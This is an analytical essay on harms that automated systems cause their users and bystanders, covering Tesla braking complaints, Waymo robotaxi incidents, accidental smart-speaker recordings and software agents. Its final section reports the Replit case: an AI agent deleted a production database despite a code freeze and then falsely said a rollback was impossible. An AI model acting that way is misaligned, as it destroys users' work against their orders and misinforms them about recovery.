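A complaint count depends on how often an effect occurs, how much people mind it and how likely they are to report it. NHTSA observed that complaints about Teslas coincided with publicity, including the 2021 recall, the opening of the investigation and press coverage.

The dates suggest how strong this influence may have been. Total complaints rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 when the investigation opened on 16 February 2022, or between four and five a day. In a letter of 4 May, NHTSA (2022) put the total at 758, an average of nearly six a day since the opening. Tesla had sent out its software updates during that period, so complaints should have fallen if they simply tracked the braking. Over the following four years, they averaged about two a week. Some of the spring complaints probably described earlier events that drivers reported only after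 hearing of the investigation.

The count also depends on where people complain. Tesla held 25,731 reports, about 22 times the 1,182 complaints NHTSA received. If each of Tesla's reports came from a different car, they would cover 3.7 percent of the 695,000 cars. However, the closing report lists 3,547 unique vehicle identification numbers. If those are all the cars involved, the share is 0.5 percent, with an average of about seven reports per car. Neither percentage includes drivers who experienced the braking but didn't report it, or accounts for how many miles people drove with the system on.

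A regulator that ranked carmakers only by complaint rates could give priority to the wrong one. When the investigations opened, Tesla had about 85 complaints per 100,000 cars and Honda had 16, but the Honda complaints alleged six crashes and the Tesla complaints none. These allegations are unverified, and NHTSA says only that the later Honda crashes "may relate" to the braking.

In the survey, 57 percent of respondents said they would tolerate hard braking. At most 0.17 percent of the Teslas led to a complaint to NHTSA, but this does not mean that real drivers are far more tolerant than the respondents. Complaining to a federal agency takes more effort than clicking a survey answer, and many Tesla drivers may never have experienced the braking.

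The two effects also differ. The car in the survey braked too hard at a stop sign, where it had to stop anyway and drivers behind could expect it to slow down. In phantom braking, the car has no reason to brake and is moving faster, so people might well tolerate it less. To compare tolerance fairly, a researcher would need to ask a random sample of owners whether their cars had braked without cause, and then find out how many of them had stopped using the system. Records from the cars could show how many had stopped without relying on owners' memories.

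Complaints would have been almost useless for detecting the rolling stop. The drivers had asked for the behaviour and had little reason to report it, and a pedestrian who saw a Tesla roll past a stop sign would probably have blamed the driver.

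## Driverless taxis and the people around them

Tesla drivers could turn the rolling stop on or off, but people who live, walk or cycle near driverless taxis have no such choice. Waymo owns its taxis and decides what software they run, and passengers decide whether to get in. Every ride also passes people who did not order it, and in November 2026 the company claimed more than half a million rides a week, according to Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*.

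When a taxi has no driver, bystanders have nobody to wave at, shout at or argue with. Residents complained about this in 2024 over a noisy car park and in 2025 over the death of a cat.

### Noise at night

In late July 2024, driverless taxis in a Waymo car park in San Francisco began honking at one another, often before dawn. The company had recently added a feature that makes a car honk when another vehicle reverses too close to it. On a city street, the reversing vehicle usually has a human driver, and a honk may alert one who is distracted. In the car park it was usually another Waymo, which has sensors facing in every direction. This difference between the street and the car park is an example of distributional shift, even though both were in the same city. *San Francisco residents fed up with self-driving cars that won’t stop honking* (Marcus, 2024) quotes a company spokesperson who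 said the feature was working well in the city, but that Waymo "didn’t quite anticipate it would happen so often in our own parking lots".

One neighbour, Randol White, had welcomed the taxis because they replaced rowdy baseball crowds. He had used Waymo several times and, as a bike commuter, thought its cars were safer to ride beside than human drivers. Then the honking started waking him up. He contacted the company and heard nothing back. "You’re just yelling into the void," he said in the Los Angeles Times article *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (2024). Waymo told the newspaper that its cars might "briefly honk" in its car parks, but White objected that it happened several times a day and at all hours. Both descriptions could be accurate, since each honk could be brief and still be one of many.

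Another neighbour, Sophia Tung, pointed two cameras at the car park and streamed the video online around the clock. She noticed that the honking got worse when the cars bunched up or when a queue backed up into the street. A Waymo director, Vishay Nihalani, appeared on the stream to apologise and answer her questions, according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*. By then engineers had updated the software at least twice, but the honking had come back one weekend, and Waymo kept using the car park.

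An empty taxi in a car park has no user to correct it, unlike a household robot, which can learn from its owner's corrections. The people who could have told the company about the problem lived in the flats next door, and one of them got to speak with the company only after the problem drew an audience online.

In Santa Monica, a similar dispute went to court. Neighbours of two Waymo charging lots had complained for more than a year about noise, lights and traffic at night. One mother said motors, beeping and workers' voices woke her son two to four nights a week, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Waymo Santa Monica charging lots banned from overnight operations*. Waymo replied that it had hired more staff, put up light and noise barriers and changed its software, and that the disturbance had fallen considerably. Some of this noise has little to do with AI, because electric taxis with human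 drivers would also need charging and cleaning.

On 27 July 2026 a judge ordered Waymo to stop using the lots between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. until the trial. He found that the harm to residents outweighed the harm to Waymo, partly because the company could still offer rides at night in cars charged during the day, according to City of Santa Monica's *Court grants City's request for preliminary injunction pausing overnight operations* (2026). He wrote that Waymo's countermeasures had not been "sufficiently successful to eliminate the public nuisance", as Santa Monica Lookout's *Waymo Can Operate Lots Overnight for Now* (2026) reported. An appeal court paused the order in August and had overturned it by mid-September, according to Hall (2026), in *Court Rules for Waymo in Santa Monica Legal Dispute*. The nuisance claim still has to go to trial.

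The judge asked how much performance Waymo would lose by not disturbing people, which is similar to calculating the slack for the robot and the rug. The robot's owner can set the slack directly, but the neighbours had to persuade a city to sue, and the appeal court paused the limit they won after less than three weeks.

Some burdens on bystanders arise only when many taxis use the same place, so an engineer who tested one car at a time would not find them. In San Diego, José Manjarrés waited an hour to charge his car because Waymos occupied the station. He said that seeing three of them at a four-spot station made him antagonistic towards the product. Finn Sadler, who sometimes waits more than half an hour, would consider going back to a petrol car if fuel were cheaper, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘They come in droves’* (2026). A single taxi at a charger is an ordinary customer,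 and the charging company EVgo said that its public sites are open to robotaxis like anyone else.

### The death of a cat

On the night of 27 October 2025, a Waymo taxi ran over KitKat, a nine-year-old cat who lived at Randa's Market in San Francisco's Mission District. The cause is in dispute. Waymo said the cat "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away", according to The Washington Times (2025). Mike Zeidan, who owns the market, told *Rolling Stone* that witnesses had seen the cat under the car and touched the car, hoping it would not move. One of them told him that "there was nobody to yell at in the car", according to Newser's *SF Rethinks Robotaxis After Waymo Kills Beloved Cat*. A driver quoted in InsideEVs' *‘Folks on the Sidewalk Started Yelling’* said the taxi swerved in front of him before people pulled the cat out from where the taxi had been.

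This difference affects how the car compares with a human driver. A careful person might also have hit a cat that darted under a moving car. But if people were already standing around a stationary car and touching it, most human drivers would have waited or got out to look. Zeidan's account is second-hand, so relying on it would be rash, but it describes an ordinary safeguard that a driverless car lacks.

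After a cat's death in San Francisco, neighbours built a shrine. Some people put up signs criticising Waymo, and others put up rival signs about how many people human drivers kill, according to Ha (2025), in *Beloved SF cat’s death fuels Waymo criticism*. Waymo expressed its "deepest sympathies" and kept its taxis running in the city.

Jackie Fielder, who represents the district on the city's Board of Supervisors, responded to the cat's death by objecting to corporate choices "that impact our neighborhoods without our consent", according to Axios' *Beloved Mission cat's death sparks call for local robotaxi oversight* (2025). She also introduced a resolution asking the state to let each county vote on driverless cars. A state commission currently issues permits for driverless taxi services. A 2024 bill, SB 915, would have let cities regulate the cars, but its backers withdrew it after a committee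 tried to remove its main provisions, according to KQED's *San Francisco Supervisor Calls for Robotaxi Reform After Waymo Kills Neighborhood Cat*. Industry experts told Mission Local that county-by-county rules would be unwieldy, but they also thought Waymo had to do better to regain the community's trust.

Pedestrians never consented to human drivers either, because the state licenses drivers without asking the people who live along their routes. A county vote would not give every bystander a choice, since a cyclist on the losing side would still have to share the road. Fielder's other point, that a human driver can get out, apologise and, after a hit-and-run, face the police, is less open to this objection, and the people around the taxi that night had no equivalent.

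### School buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and must stay stopped, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymos stopped for school buses but drove on while they were still required to wait.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote, explains why Waymo's cars sometimes stopped correctly for a school bus and then drove off. The company designs its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new method of predicting what other road users were about to do. With that software, a stopped car sometimes calculated that it was in the school bus's way and drove off to clear the path. Staying stopped for a school bus and keeping out of its way are both sensible rules, but the car followed the wrong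 one. Waymo corrected the software to give staying stopped priority.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes one case in Atlanta. The taxi came out of a side street on the bus's right and stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove down its left side, passing close to children who were getting off. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it very likely that there had been other cases.

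| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | The taxi in Atlanta drives around the bus |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the correction in all its cars |
| 20 November | The Austin school district counts 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year |
| 1 December | Another pass occurs in Austin |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
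| 12 January 2026 | A taxi in Austin passes a bus after a remote worker gives it a wrong answer |
| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the correction worked |

Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter of 20 November, states that five of the 19 passes came after Waymo assured the school district on 5 November that the updates were in place. In one of the five, a student who had just crossed in front of the taxi was still in the road. Some of these taxis may not yet have had the correction, since installation took until 17 November. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Probing Reports of Waymos Illegally Passing School Buses 19 Times* (2025) reported a pass on 1 December, which that delay cannot explain. Waymo traced 12 citations to the fault, fewer than the number of passes in Austin alone, so some of the passes either drew no citation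 or had another cause.

In its letter, the Austin school district demanded that Waymo take its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. The company refused. "They disagreed with our risk assessment," a district official said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Wayne Sneed, the district's police chief, thought that anyone concerned about students should stop doing what records showed to be unsafe, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. According to Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, Atlanta's schools urged their bus drivers to take extra care when a Waymo was near a stop, which gave the drivers extra work because of a service that does nothing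 for them.

Waymo had updated the last of the cars two weeks before it decided to file the recall, so the recall did not change them. But it put the defect on the public record and gave NHTSA a specific remedy to check. Most of the incidents NHTSA now knows of happened after that remedy was supposedly complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026.

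The pass on 12 January resulted instead from a human error. The empty taxi was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the worker answered "No". NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigators, counts six vehicles that passed the bus, five of them ordinary passenger cars. Reordering the car's priorities could not have prevented this, because the car waited until the worker gave it the wrong answer.

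None of these illegal passes of school buses caused a collision, but such a pass could kill a child, which makes it safety-critical in the ordinary sense. Waymo kept its service running despite them. In May 2026, however, it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The company has its own reasons to stop for floods, since a stalled taxi strands its passenger and blocks a road, whereas a taxi that passes a school bus still completes its trip.

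### What people demand and what they use

The Austin school district demanded a guarantee that human drivers come nowhere near meeting. The district records a little over 7,000 illegal passes, presumably a year, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Nobody has proposed banning human drivers during school-bus hours. The count doesn't prove that Waymo's cars were safer around buses, because Austin has far more human drivers. A fair comparison would need the number of times each kind of driver met a stopped bus.

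One reply to such demands is that people ask for near-perfection in principle and then use the service anyway. The Los Angeles Times article *‘I feel safer around a Waymo.’* (2026) reports that thousands signed up on the day Waymo launched in San Diego, Denver and Tampa. Jessie Wolinsky, who is legally blind, has taken 644 Waymo rides around San Francisco. Waymo let her ride in a car by herself for the first time, and she values being safe from sexual assault by a driver. She is comparing the taxi with rides with human drivers, which in her experience carry real dangers.

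Ridership is good evidence of what riders think of driverless taxis, but it provides little evidence of what bystanders think. Bystanders can't refuse the taxis, so there is no record of what they put up with. White would have counted as a satisfied customer even on the nights when the honking kept him awake. Half a million weekly rides are compatible with some neighbours liking the taxis, some hating them, and many never having thought about them.

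Bystanders' views of driverless taxis are also mixed. Kendra Ramsey, head of the California Bicycle Coalition, regards Waymo's expansion as a safety benefit and praises its engineers for considering how cyclists behave. Cyclists have reason to want better drivers, since preventable bicycle deaths in the United States rose from 1,015 in 2015 to 1,392 in 2024. Labour unions and safety advocates opposed the same expansion, partly because glitches had blocked emergency crews. Organisations that lobby a regulator speak for their own members, so a representative survey of people who live near the taxis but do not ride in them would be better evidence of bystanders' views than any of these statements.

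### Better than a human driver

Waymo defends its taxis mainly by comparing them with human drivers. It claims 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes that cause injury, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. When it announced the school-bus recall, it also cited twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, as Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reported. If these figures are right, bystanders gain more from the taxis than they lose, and human drivers will injure more pedestrians in a city that holds the cars back until they are flawless.

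Waymo made the same comparison with human drivers for a single crash. On 23 January 2026, one of its taxis hit a girl who had run into the road near her elementary school in Santa Monica, and she had minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to its model. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so a collision at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph.

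However, that calculation starts with the car already travelling at 17 mph. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby, and a cautious driver might have slowed down well before the girl appeared. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools at drop-off time, which the calculation does not cover.

People can accept all of Waymo's statistics and still think bystanders are owed more than a lower average crash rate. Suppose human drivers in some city cause 100 injury crashes a year, and driverless cars would cause 18 over the same distance. That improvement is a reason to have the taxis. But if 3 of the 18 crashes injure children at bus stops because of a fault the company knows about, and the company could prevent them by keeping its cars away from those stops at certain hours, it could not justify leaving the fault in place to the children's parents by pointing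 to the 82 crashes avoided.

An average can also leave out new kinds of problems. A CNN investigation found that the taxis may reduce many of the risks of human driving while disrupting emergency crews and having close calls with pedestrians and cyclists (Maxwell, 2026, *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*). Crash statistics do not include a fire engine delayed by a stationary taxi. A software fault can also affect every taxi that shares the software, whereas a careless person drives only one car. Waymo estimated that all 3,067 recalled vehicles had the school-bus defect. However, the company could send its correction to the whole fleet in 12 days, faster than any city could retrain its drivers.

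The choice is harder when the alternative to a driverless taxi is a human driver. Austin's proposed pause covered more than eight hours of each school day. If most passengers had ordered a human-driven taxi instead, those drivers might have driven more dangerously than the Waymos on the same streets, including past the same buses. Keeping Waymos off the bus routes at the scheduled times would have disrupted the service less and protected the same children, though it would not have given the district the guarantee it wanted.

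On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) imposed a similarly limited restriction, barring Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. On 5 November, three Waymos had entered a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame. The next day another had tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. Nobody was hurt. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of the danger to construction workers, according to CBS News. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) noted that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling.

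The DMV acted because earlier corrections had not fixed the problem. Waymo had paused its freeway rides in May after similar incidents and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. It resumed freeway rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. In one of the May incidents, a taxi sped up through a construction zone while police chased it. Its passenger, Elliot Slade, was terrified and told his fiancée that they were going to die. Unlike Slade, the construction workers had not chosen to ride in a driverless taxi.

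The ban doesn't apply to ordinary streets, and it lasts until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The company also suspended freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority. Protecting the workers in this way may make trips longer and more expensive for passengers.

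## Voice assistants that record or buy by accident

A smart speaker is an internet-connected loudspeaker with a microphone and a voice assistant, such as Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri or Google Assistant. When someone says its wake word ("Alexa", for example), it sends the speech that follows to the company's servers, which produce a reply. Sometimes it responds to speech not meant for it, and may buy something or record a few seconds of conversation. The owner will notice an unwanted parcel but may never learn about a recording.

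### The dollhouse orders

In January 2017, a six-year-old in Dallas asked her family's Amazon Echo, "can you play dollhouse with me and get me a dollhouse?" According to The Verge's *Amazon’s Alexa started ordering people dollhouses after hearing its name on TV* (2017), the Echo ordered a dollhouse and four pounds of sugar cookies. Her parents gave the dollhouse to a children's hospital and set a code for future purchases. When a San Diego morning show covered the story, its anchor, Jim Patton, said the words "Alexa ordered me a dollhouse" on air, and some viewers complained that this had set off their own Echos.

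Oregon State University's repository lists this as a case in which Alexa ordered dollhouses for people watching the broadcast, and Fortune (2017) also described mistaken purchases. There is little evidence that any orders were completed. Patton told The Verge that the station had received a handful of reports of devices trying to order, but he didn't think any purchase had gone through. Snopes, a fact-checking site, found no viewer who had received a dollhouse. Its staff tried to reproduce the accident on two devices, but Alexa always asked them to confirm before buying anything.

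Amazon told Adweek that even the girl's order was unlikely, because she would have had to request two items and confirm each. But her family had a dollhouse to give away, so some order presumably went through.

The confirmation question gives the owner a chance to prevent the purchase. If that fails, a parcel arrives, and Amazon offers free returns on physical products. The owner can then switch off voice purchasing. An accidental recording involves no confirmation question, and no parcel arrives to alert the owner.

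### How a speaker detects its wake word

Apple's *Hey Siri* describes the first steps an iPhone takes to detect the phrase "Hey Siri". The microphone samples the sound 16,000 times a second, and software divides it into slices of about a hundredth of a second. A neural network processes about twenty slices at a time and estimates which speech sounds they contain. The software combines these estimates into a score for how likely it is that someone said the phrase, and Siri activates if the score passes a threshold.

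A false accept occurs when the detector wakes to something other than its wake phrase. Apple's *Personalized Hey Siri* gives "are you serious" and "in Syria today" as examples. A false reject occurs when the detector misses the wake phrase. Lowering the threshold for waking reduces false rejects but increases false accepts. In a later design, Apple added stricter checks after the first detector, including one that analyses the whole utterance for signs that the person was not addressing Siri. Better checks can reduce both errors, but the company still has to decide how certain the software must be before it responds.

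The invented figures below show the trade-off for a household that gives 600 commands a month. In this example, the owner notices every missed command, because they have to repeat it, but only one in ten unwanted recordings.

| Threshold | Missed commands | Unwanted recordings | All errors | Errors the owner notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 80 | 86 | 14 |
| Middle | 18 | 20 | 38 | 20 |
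| High | 60 | 3 | 63 | about 60 |

The middle threshold produces the fewest errors, but the low one produces the fewest that the owner notices. A company that adjusted the threshold to minimise complaints would therefore choose the low one, even if it had no intention of spying, and its speakers would make four times as many unwanted recordings as at the middle setting. Counting errors isn't a perfect guide either, since someone might mind one recording of a family argument more than having to repeat twenty commands.

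### How often speakers wake by mistake

Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, measured false accepts by playing television to smart speakers. They played 134 hours of 12 shows, containing more than a million words, twice in the United States and twice in Britain. A camera recorded when each speaker's light came on. The researchers also monitored internet traffic and, for Amazon and Google devices, checked the companies' logs of recordings. They counted a misactivation when a speaker woke and the subtitles did not contain its wake word. The San Diego broadcast would not have counted under this definition, because Patton did say "Alexa".

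The paper's best-known figure, 0.95 misactivations per hour, is the highest rate for any combination of device and show, not an average. It comes from an older Echo Dot with the wake word "Echo" during the teen drama *Riverdale*. In the American tests, the Harman Kardon Invoke, which uses Microsoft's Cortana, misactivated most often overall, at 54 different points in the shows. That is one misactivation every two and a half to five hours of television, depending on how many of these recurred in the second round.

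Some of the phrases resembled the wake word, such as "Hey, Charity," which activated Siri, and "according to," which activated Cortana. Others had no obvious resemblance, and the researchers often couldn't reproduce the effect by reading the lines aloud. Most misactivations recurred in fewer than a quarter of the replays. Owners would therefore struggle to learn which phrases to avoid or to show anyone the problem.

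On every device, half of the misactivations lasted about four seconds or less. On Apple's HomePod, a tenth lasted ten seconds or more, long enough to capture a sentence or two of private conversation. The harm depends on what people are saying and who later listens to the recording.

The speakers showed a light when they were active. On Amazon and Google devices, the camera and the company's log agreed on more than 96 percent of misactivations, and the log contained a recording without the camera detecting a light in only one case. An owner who watched the speaker all day would notice nearly all of them. But the researchers needed a camera to watch that closely, and someone cooking dinner with their back to the speaker will miss a light that comes on for four seconds.

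The company's servers may detect a false activation that the owner misses. According to Dubois and colleagues, voice assistants can already distinguish many false activations from real ones once the audio reaches the cloud. They suggest doing this check on the smart speaker itself, so that the audio never leaves the house.

Three months later, the Echo Dots woke less often to some of the same clips. Amazon may have been adapting its detection, possibly by building profiles of the voices around each device. If it was building profiles, it would be collecting more information about the household in order to reduce unwanted recordings.

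Television only roughly reproduces the speech in a home. It has almost constant dialogue in hundreds of voices, which probably raises the number of misactivations, although the camera may also have missed some. Spanish dialogue and unclear speech seemed to cause more of them, so people who speak English with a strong accent may face more accidental recordings than a test with clear native speakers would suggest.

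### What owners found in their own recordings

For *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users*, Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues (2019) surveyed 116 American owners of Amazon and Google speakers in February 2019. A browser extension retrieved each participant's stored recordings and played back five at random, without giving the researchers access to them. Participants therefore reacted to recordings of their own households, whereas respondents in the survey on splashing robots had to imagine the side effect.

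More than 10 percent of the recordings were accidental. They contained background noise, the television, or people who weren't talking to the device. One participant had a friend named Alexa, whose visits set off the Echo. The true share was probably higher, because the extension left out recordings that the assistant had marked as invalid. The median participant had about 1,850 recordings and had owned the speaker for 14 months. At 10 percent, that is roughly 185 accidental recordings, or one every two or three days.

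Only 48 percent of participants knew that the companies kept recordings indefinitely, while 41 percent thought the companies kept them temporarily and 4 percent thought they kept none. Fifty-six percent had not heard of the page where they could review their recordings. One participant, who had not known about the storage, was "kind of shocked to hear my son's voice".

Most participants were less troubled. They described their commands as mundane, and 55 percent did not want to delete any of the recordings they heard. But they considered permanent storage unacceptable for 47 percent of the recordings. They were more protective of children and guests than of themselves, and guests never agreed to the speaker's privacy policy.

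Before the survey, 19 percent of respondents had done something to protect their privacy, such as switching off the microphone. Afterwards, 24 percent said they intended to act on what they had just learned. One of them thanked the researchers and wrote, "I feel like I need to be more cautious." Respondents had owned their device for at least a month, yet 10 to 20 minutes of information prompted a sizeable minority to reconsider how they used it. Malkin and colleagues did not check later whether people acted on these intentions.

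The sample probably understates how much people mind. It left out people who had refused to buy a speaker because of privacy concerns, and having to install an extension may have deterred cautious owners. It also included only people who could control the speaker, although others in the house may appear in its recordings.

### Learning about it from the news

Malkin and colleagues ran their survey before the public knew that Amazon employees listened to some recordings to improve Alexa, and they asked about this as a hypothetical. For 31 percent of recordings, participants found it unacceptable for a human to do quality control, compared with 15 percent for a computer program.

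The news broke two months later. *Feature Creep or Just Plain Creepy?*, a study of voice assistants, notes that it surprised people. American searches for "Alexa privacy" peaked that April, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Smart speakers & privacy choices*. *Privacy and Smart Speakers*, a later survey of British owners, found that the owners' strongest concern was third parties, such as contractors who listen to recordings.

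Later American figures also suggest greater unease. In Malkin and colleagues' survey, 28 percent of owners said they had at some point had privacy concerns about their speaker. In a Pew Research Center survey cited by Carnegie Mellon, more than half of owners were somewhat or very concerned about the data such devices collect. Voicebot's *Privacy Concerns Rise Significantly* (2020) reports that 33 percent of American adults named worries about recording as a top reason for not buying one, more than double the share in 2018.

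The news about human listeners is a plausible reason for some of this increase, but the surveys can't establish that. They used different questions and different respondents, and someone who names a privacy concern as a reason not to buy a speaker may not have wanted one anyway. The surveys also all predate the current generation of assistants.

### The Siri and Google settlements

Apple agreed in December 2024 to pay $95 million to settle a class action alleging that Siri eavesdropped on private conversations. The settlement received final approval in September 2025, according to The News International's *Google agrees to $68 million settlement over voice assistant spying lawsuit*. Apple denied wrongdoing, as Thubron noted in *Google agrees to $68 million settlement in voice assistant eavesdropping lawsuit*.

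The case against Google began in 2019. That year, the Belgian broadcaster VRT NWS reported that workers who reviewed Google Assistant's audio had heard private conversations (Bonifield, *Google will settle its Assistant spying lawsuit for $68 million*, 2026). The plaintiffs also objected to advertisements they received after false accepts (Insurance Journal, *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million*, 2026). Participants in Malkin and colleagues' study had disliked this kind of use most. For nearly half of their recordings, they found it unacceptable for the speaker's maker to use the audio for promotional offers.

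Google denied the allegations, and a court approved its $68 million settlement on 13 October 2026. According to National Law Review's *HEY GOOGLE, THAT’LL BE 68 MILLION!*, people who bought a Google device could expect about $18 to $56 each. Users and members of their households could expect about $2 to $10 if Google obtained their speech when the assistant activated by mistake, or passed their speech to an outside reviewer. Household members could claim even if they had never chosen to use the device, but visitors could not.

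The smaller payments reflect the weaker legal position of the people whose speech was recorded, because the court had earlier refused to let them sue as a group. Neither the payments nor the roughly 1.49 million claims, which the court took as support for the settlement, measure how much people minded being recorded. People may file a claim for a few dollars even if they don't mind the recordings, and some who would be horrified may not know that the recordings exist. The settlement covers devices bought since May 2016, so some people could have learned only a decade later that their speaker might have recorded them.

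### Tolerance for an effect that nobody noticed

In a study by Malkin and colleagues, 72 percent of participants said they had never had privacy concerns about their speaker. Some of them had presumably noticed accidental recordings and accepted them, while others had never noticed any and so couldn't report minding them. The 72 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how many people tolerate accidental recordings.

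Playing people their own recordings helps to separate the two groups, but each person heard only five clips. If accidental recordings were spread evenly across participants, only about four in ten would have heard one. Many of the people who wanted nothing deleted may therefore have been judging only deliberate requests, such as for music or the weather.

Asking owners about accidental recordings also changes what they know. Once an owner has heard the recordings, a researcher who repeats the question a month later is studying a better-informed person. Finding out late gives owners something else to judge. Someone told on the first day that the speaker would make a stray recording every few days might have accepted this in exchange for the convenience. The same person may be angry to find nearly two hundred recordings after a year, because the company could have made this clear and did not.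 A survey that asks only whether the recordings are acceptable would miss this objection to the company's silence.

Finding out what a device has recorded might also reassure people. One of Malkin and colleagues' participants suspected that the speaker was recording everything for government agencies, and would probably find a log of requests for kitchen timers less alarming. Families who expected to stop noticing the camera on a home robot could likewise be relieved or dismayed by what it had stored, and their lack of complaints beforehand would not help anyone predict which.

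Automatic deletion would limit the harm from accidental recordings, and 78 percent of Malkin and colleagues' participants said they would probably switch it on. Those who wanted a fixed time limit chose a median of 28 days. But deletion also removes the recordings that would show owners how often their speaker records by mistake. With a 28-day limit, an owner who checked the log once a year would find only the last four weeks of accidental recordings.

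## Software agents that delete data or exceed their instructions

A software agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that can act on a computer as well as write text. It reads the task, issues a command such as opening a file or changing a database, reads the result and issues the next command. Each command runs with whatever access the user or company has given the agent. With the right passwords, an agent can delete a company's records, which is more harmful than a smart speaker mishearing someone and ordering a dollhouse.

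An instruction such as "change nothing without asking me" becomes part of the text the model reads. It makes a forbidden command less likely but doesn't block it. Access rights can block it, because a command to alter the database fails if the agent's account lacks permission, whatever the model writes. A user who has given a clear order may assume that the data are safe when the only safeguard is the model's tendency to follow orders.

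### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor and the founder of SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose customers create software by describing what they want. He had called a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. According to SFist (2025), he had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted his entire production database anyway, the database a live application uses.

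Replit can roll a project back to an earlier state, but the agent then wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. LatestLY quotes his later post: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, so it is unclear how much work it took.

The data were recoverable all along, but a less persistent user might have believed the agent's answer and started again from nothing. Lemkin's most convenient source of information was the agent that had deleted the data. Recovery can also undo other work. According to The Stack, a Replit rollback affects the whole development environment, including the user's own edits and the conversation with the agent. Someone who restores yesterday's database this way may lose a day of good work.

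In its messages, the agent also called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment". According to Tom's Hardware, it rated the deletion 95 out of 100 as a data catastrophe and blamed it on having "panicked instead of thinking". This explanation is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model composes such explanations after the event, much as it composes any other text, and this agent had just been wrong about whether the data still existed. The rating also looks too high, since the data was recovered.

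Lemkin wrote that he understood Replit, like any tool, had flaws, but he asked how anyone could use it for a live product "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database". He objected to the disobedience as much as to the loss. Someone who loses data because of a vague instruction can write a better one next time, but Lemkin had already given the right instruction, so he had no obvious way to prevent a repeat.

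Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered a refund. The company began to separate development databases from production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and promised a "planning-only" mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent but it cannot make them. Separating the databases is a form of environment shaping. If the agent makes the same mistake again, it should destroy only a test copy. Somebody still has to move finished work into the live application, and an agent that helps will need access to production systems.

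### Which actions people want to approve

Lemkin had asked to see every change in advance. Most people would find that tiresome with an agent that books restaurants, so designers need to know which actions an agent should ask about first. In *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) studied this at Apple for actions in phone apps. They held four workshops with 12 experts in language models, AI safety and user interfaces, who revised a draft list of the consequences an action can have. The final list has 10 general categories, divided into 35 specific ones.

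Reversibility needed the most rethinking. The draft had three levels, and the experts concluded that these were too simple.

| How the user can undo the action | Example |
|---|---|
| At once | Switching dark mode on or off |
| In several steps | Restoring a deleted account after confirming ownership |
| In several steps, before a deadline | Retracting a message within two minutes |
| Differently at different stages | Cancelling an order before it ships, or returning the goods afterwards |
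| Only with outside help | Asking customer service to restore an account |

Time limits on undoing an action are a particular problem with agents, because an agent can work while its user is asleep or in a meeting. A message that the user could have retracted at 2:01 may be permanent when they look at their phone at 2:30. The experts also distinguished undoing an action from removing its traces, since a person who cancels an order may still receive confirmation emails. Some actions are also hard to check. If an app fails to turn off the garden watering, the owner may find out from the water bill.

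Zhang and colleagues then asked 15 people to explore a selection of 97 popular apps, using test accounts, and to record actions they would be uncomfortable leaving to an agent. A team of 16 annotators rated the results. The researchers had 209 recordings after discarding incomplete ones. The recording counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Rating | What the annotators wanted | Recordings |
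|---|---|---|
| Minimal impact | The agent acts without asking | 56 (26.8%) |
| Moderate impact | The agent asks first, or shows a summary | 103 (49.3%) |
| Significant impact | The person does it themselves | 50 (23.9%) |

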